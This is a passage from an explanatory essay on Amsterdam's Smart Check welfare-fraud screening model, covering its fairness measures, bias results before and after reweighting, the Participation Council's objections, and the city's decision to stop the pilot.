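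Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, income and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The developers chose a kind of model whose scores people can trace back to individual facts. If an applicant scored above 0.56, an employee would check whether an investigation was necessary. A second employee would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

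The city let journalists examine much of this. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the code and results. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, but saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

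For the original model, those totals included the following rates.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the measure in the third row, which researchers call the false positive share, because it wanted groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally. It rejected the one in the second row as too focused on the model's efficiency. The city made a clear value judgement and gave a reason for it, which is more than most formal fairness reports do.

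The city could have met its chosen standard exactly and still faced a reasonable complaint from honest non-Dutch applicants. The table implies that about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigating (17.7/43.9), compared with 53 per cent of Dutch applicants (13.7/25.9). If developers had adjusted the model so that it wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged (13.7/40.3), against 26 per cent for a Dutch one. This calculation takes past investigators' labels as correct, although the city admitted that labelling was open to interpretation.

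### Bias before and after reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

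Developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records needed investigating, compared with 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 50/60 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 50/40, the group is weighted as an even split. Western applicants also come out even if the 40 who needed investigating count as 50/40 each and the other 60 as 50/60. The model is then less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs that an applicant needs investigating.

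This largely worked on the earlier applications, but the team corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew after reweighting. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong, which the city had decided not to equalise, also grew.

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, this time with real consequences. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, including by the caseworkers whose record the city had checked for comparison.

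| Who or what did the screening | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. This may be partly because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

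The city's project page on Openresearch.Amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Its claims about performance conflict with those of Lighthouse Reports, which has published its data and methods in much more detail. On bias, both accounts could be right, because the city could have measured a difference between groups and still been unable to prove or rule out discrimination. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. The figure for women is 22 per cent higher, but even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

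The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Screening went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a choice and that nobody was treating it as one. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but postponed it several times.

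People who looked up Smart Check in the national algorithm register would not have learned how the pilot went. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use. Yet it still presents the model as more accurate than staff and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It gives neither the threshold nor the fairness measure, and its section on considerations lists only advantages. Journalists who requested the underlying documents could see that the project was careful and rather frank, but an applicant who relied on the register would have seen only a promotional description.

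### What the clients' council objected to

In autumn 2021, before any of these results, the team had presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives who advised the city on welfare. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

Its members objected to variables such as year of birth, because they thought it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch too few people, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They did not want the city to use algorithms on residents' data without openness and democratic control.

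The team took some of this advice, removing age and other variables, and went ahead with the pilot. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, confirmed that the members had distrusted the project from the start.

The 3 per cent figure was central to the disagreement. If it applied to the pilot, about 48 of 1,600 applications were fraudulent. Caseworkers who flagged 7 per cent would pick out 112 people, and even if they caught every fraudulent applicant, 64 of those people would be innocent of fraud. This supports the council's complaint about proportionality. But the city was also looking for honest mistakes, and correcting one before payments start can save a person from a debt later. How many needless investigations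 that benefit justifies depends on how bad an investigation is for the person investigated, which welfare recipients knew more about than the developers did.

### What a better fairness score could have answered

Some objections were about unequal treatment, and better results could have at least partly answered them. If a larger pilot had found only small gaps by age, sex and nationality, the council would have had less reason to fear discrimination, and Groot Wassink would have had the assurance he wanted.

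Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised a harder version of this objection, arguing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Analysts can test smaller groups, but these soon contain too few people for a useful test, a problem that New York's hiring audits also faced. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an April 2026 interview, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues that developers can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and suggests it might be better to prevent people from committing fraud in the first place.

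A better fairness score could not have resolved the complaint about privacy, because the city would have processed the same data about every applicant even if every fairness gap had been zero. It also could not have given residents a say in whether to use the system. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about people's past to judge what they will do next, and asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should deal with the rising cost of living and its distrust of recipients. Improving the model would not have resolved these objections, because they concerned the system's purpose.

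According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of benefit recipients found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not overcome their basic opposition. Appeals are also poorly suited to this system, because a person who gets her benefit after having her bank statements examined and receiving a home visit has no refusal to appeal against. She has still suffered the harm that the city's fairness measure was meant to count.

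### What each case lacked

Reviewers in Australia were willing to question the income averaging rule, but their rulings did not reliably reach the people who could change it. Publishing the rulings and making someone responsible for spotting the pattern in them might have ended averaging years earlier.

The same reform would have done little for Dutch parents, because their cases reached a court that could change the rule but defended it for eight years. The parents needed reviewers who would ask whether the repayment was out of proportion to the mistake. Once the court did ask, a few rulings could help hundreds of people.

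Amsterdam's officials and welfare recipients disagreed about what the system was for. The city wanted to spare honest applicants from investigation, while the Participation Council thought the system would expand the surveillance it had long opposed. The Participation Council could advise the city but could not stop the project. The elected city council was the natural place to settle the disagreement, but its members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after officials had worked on it for years.
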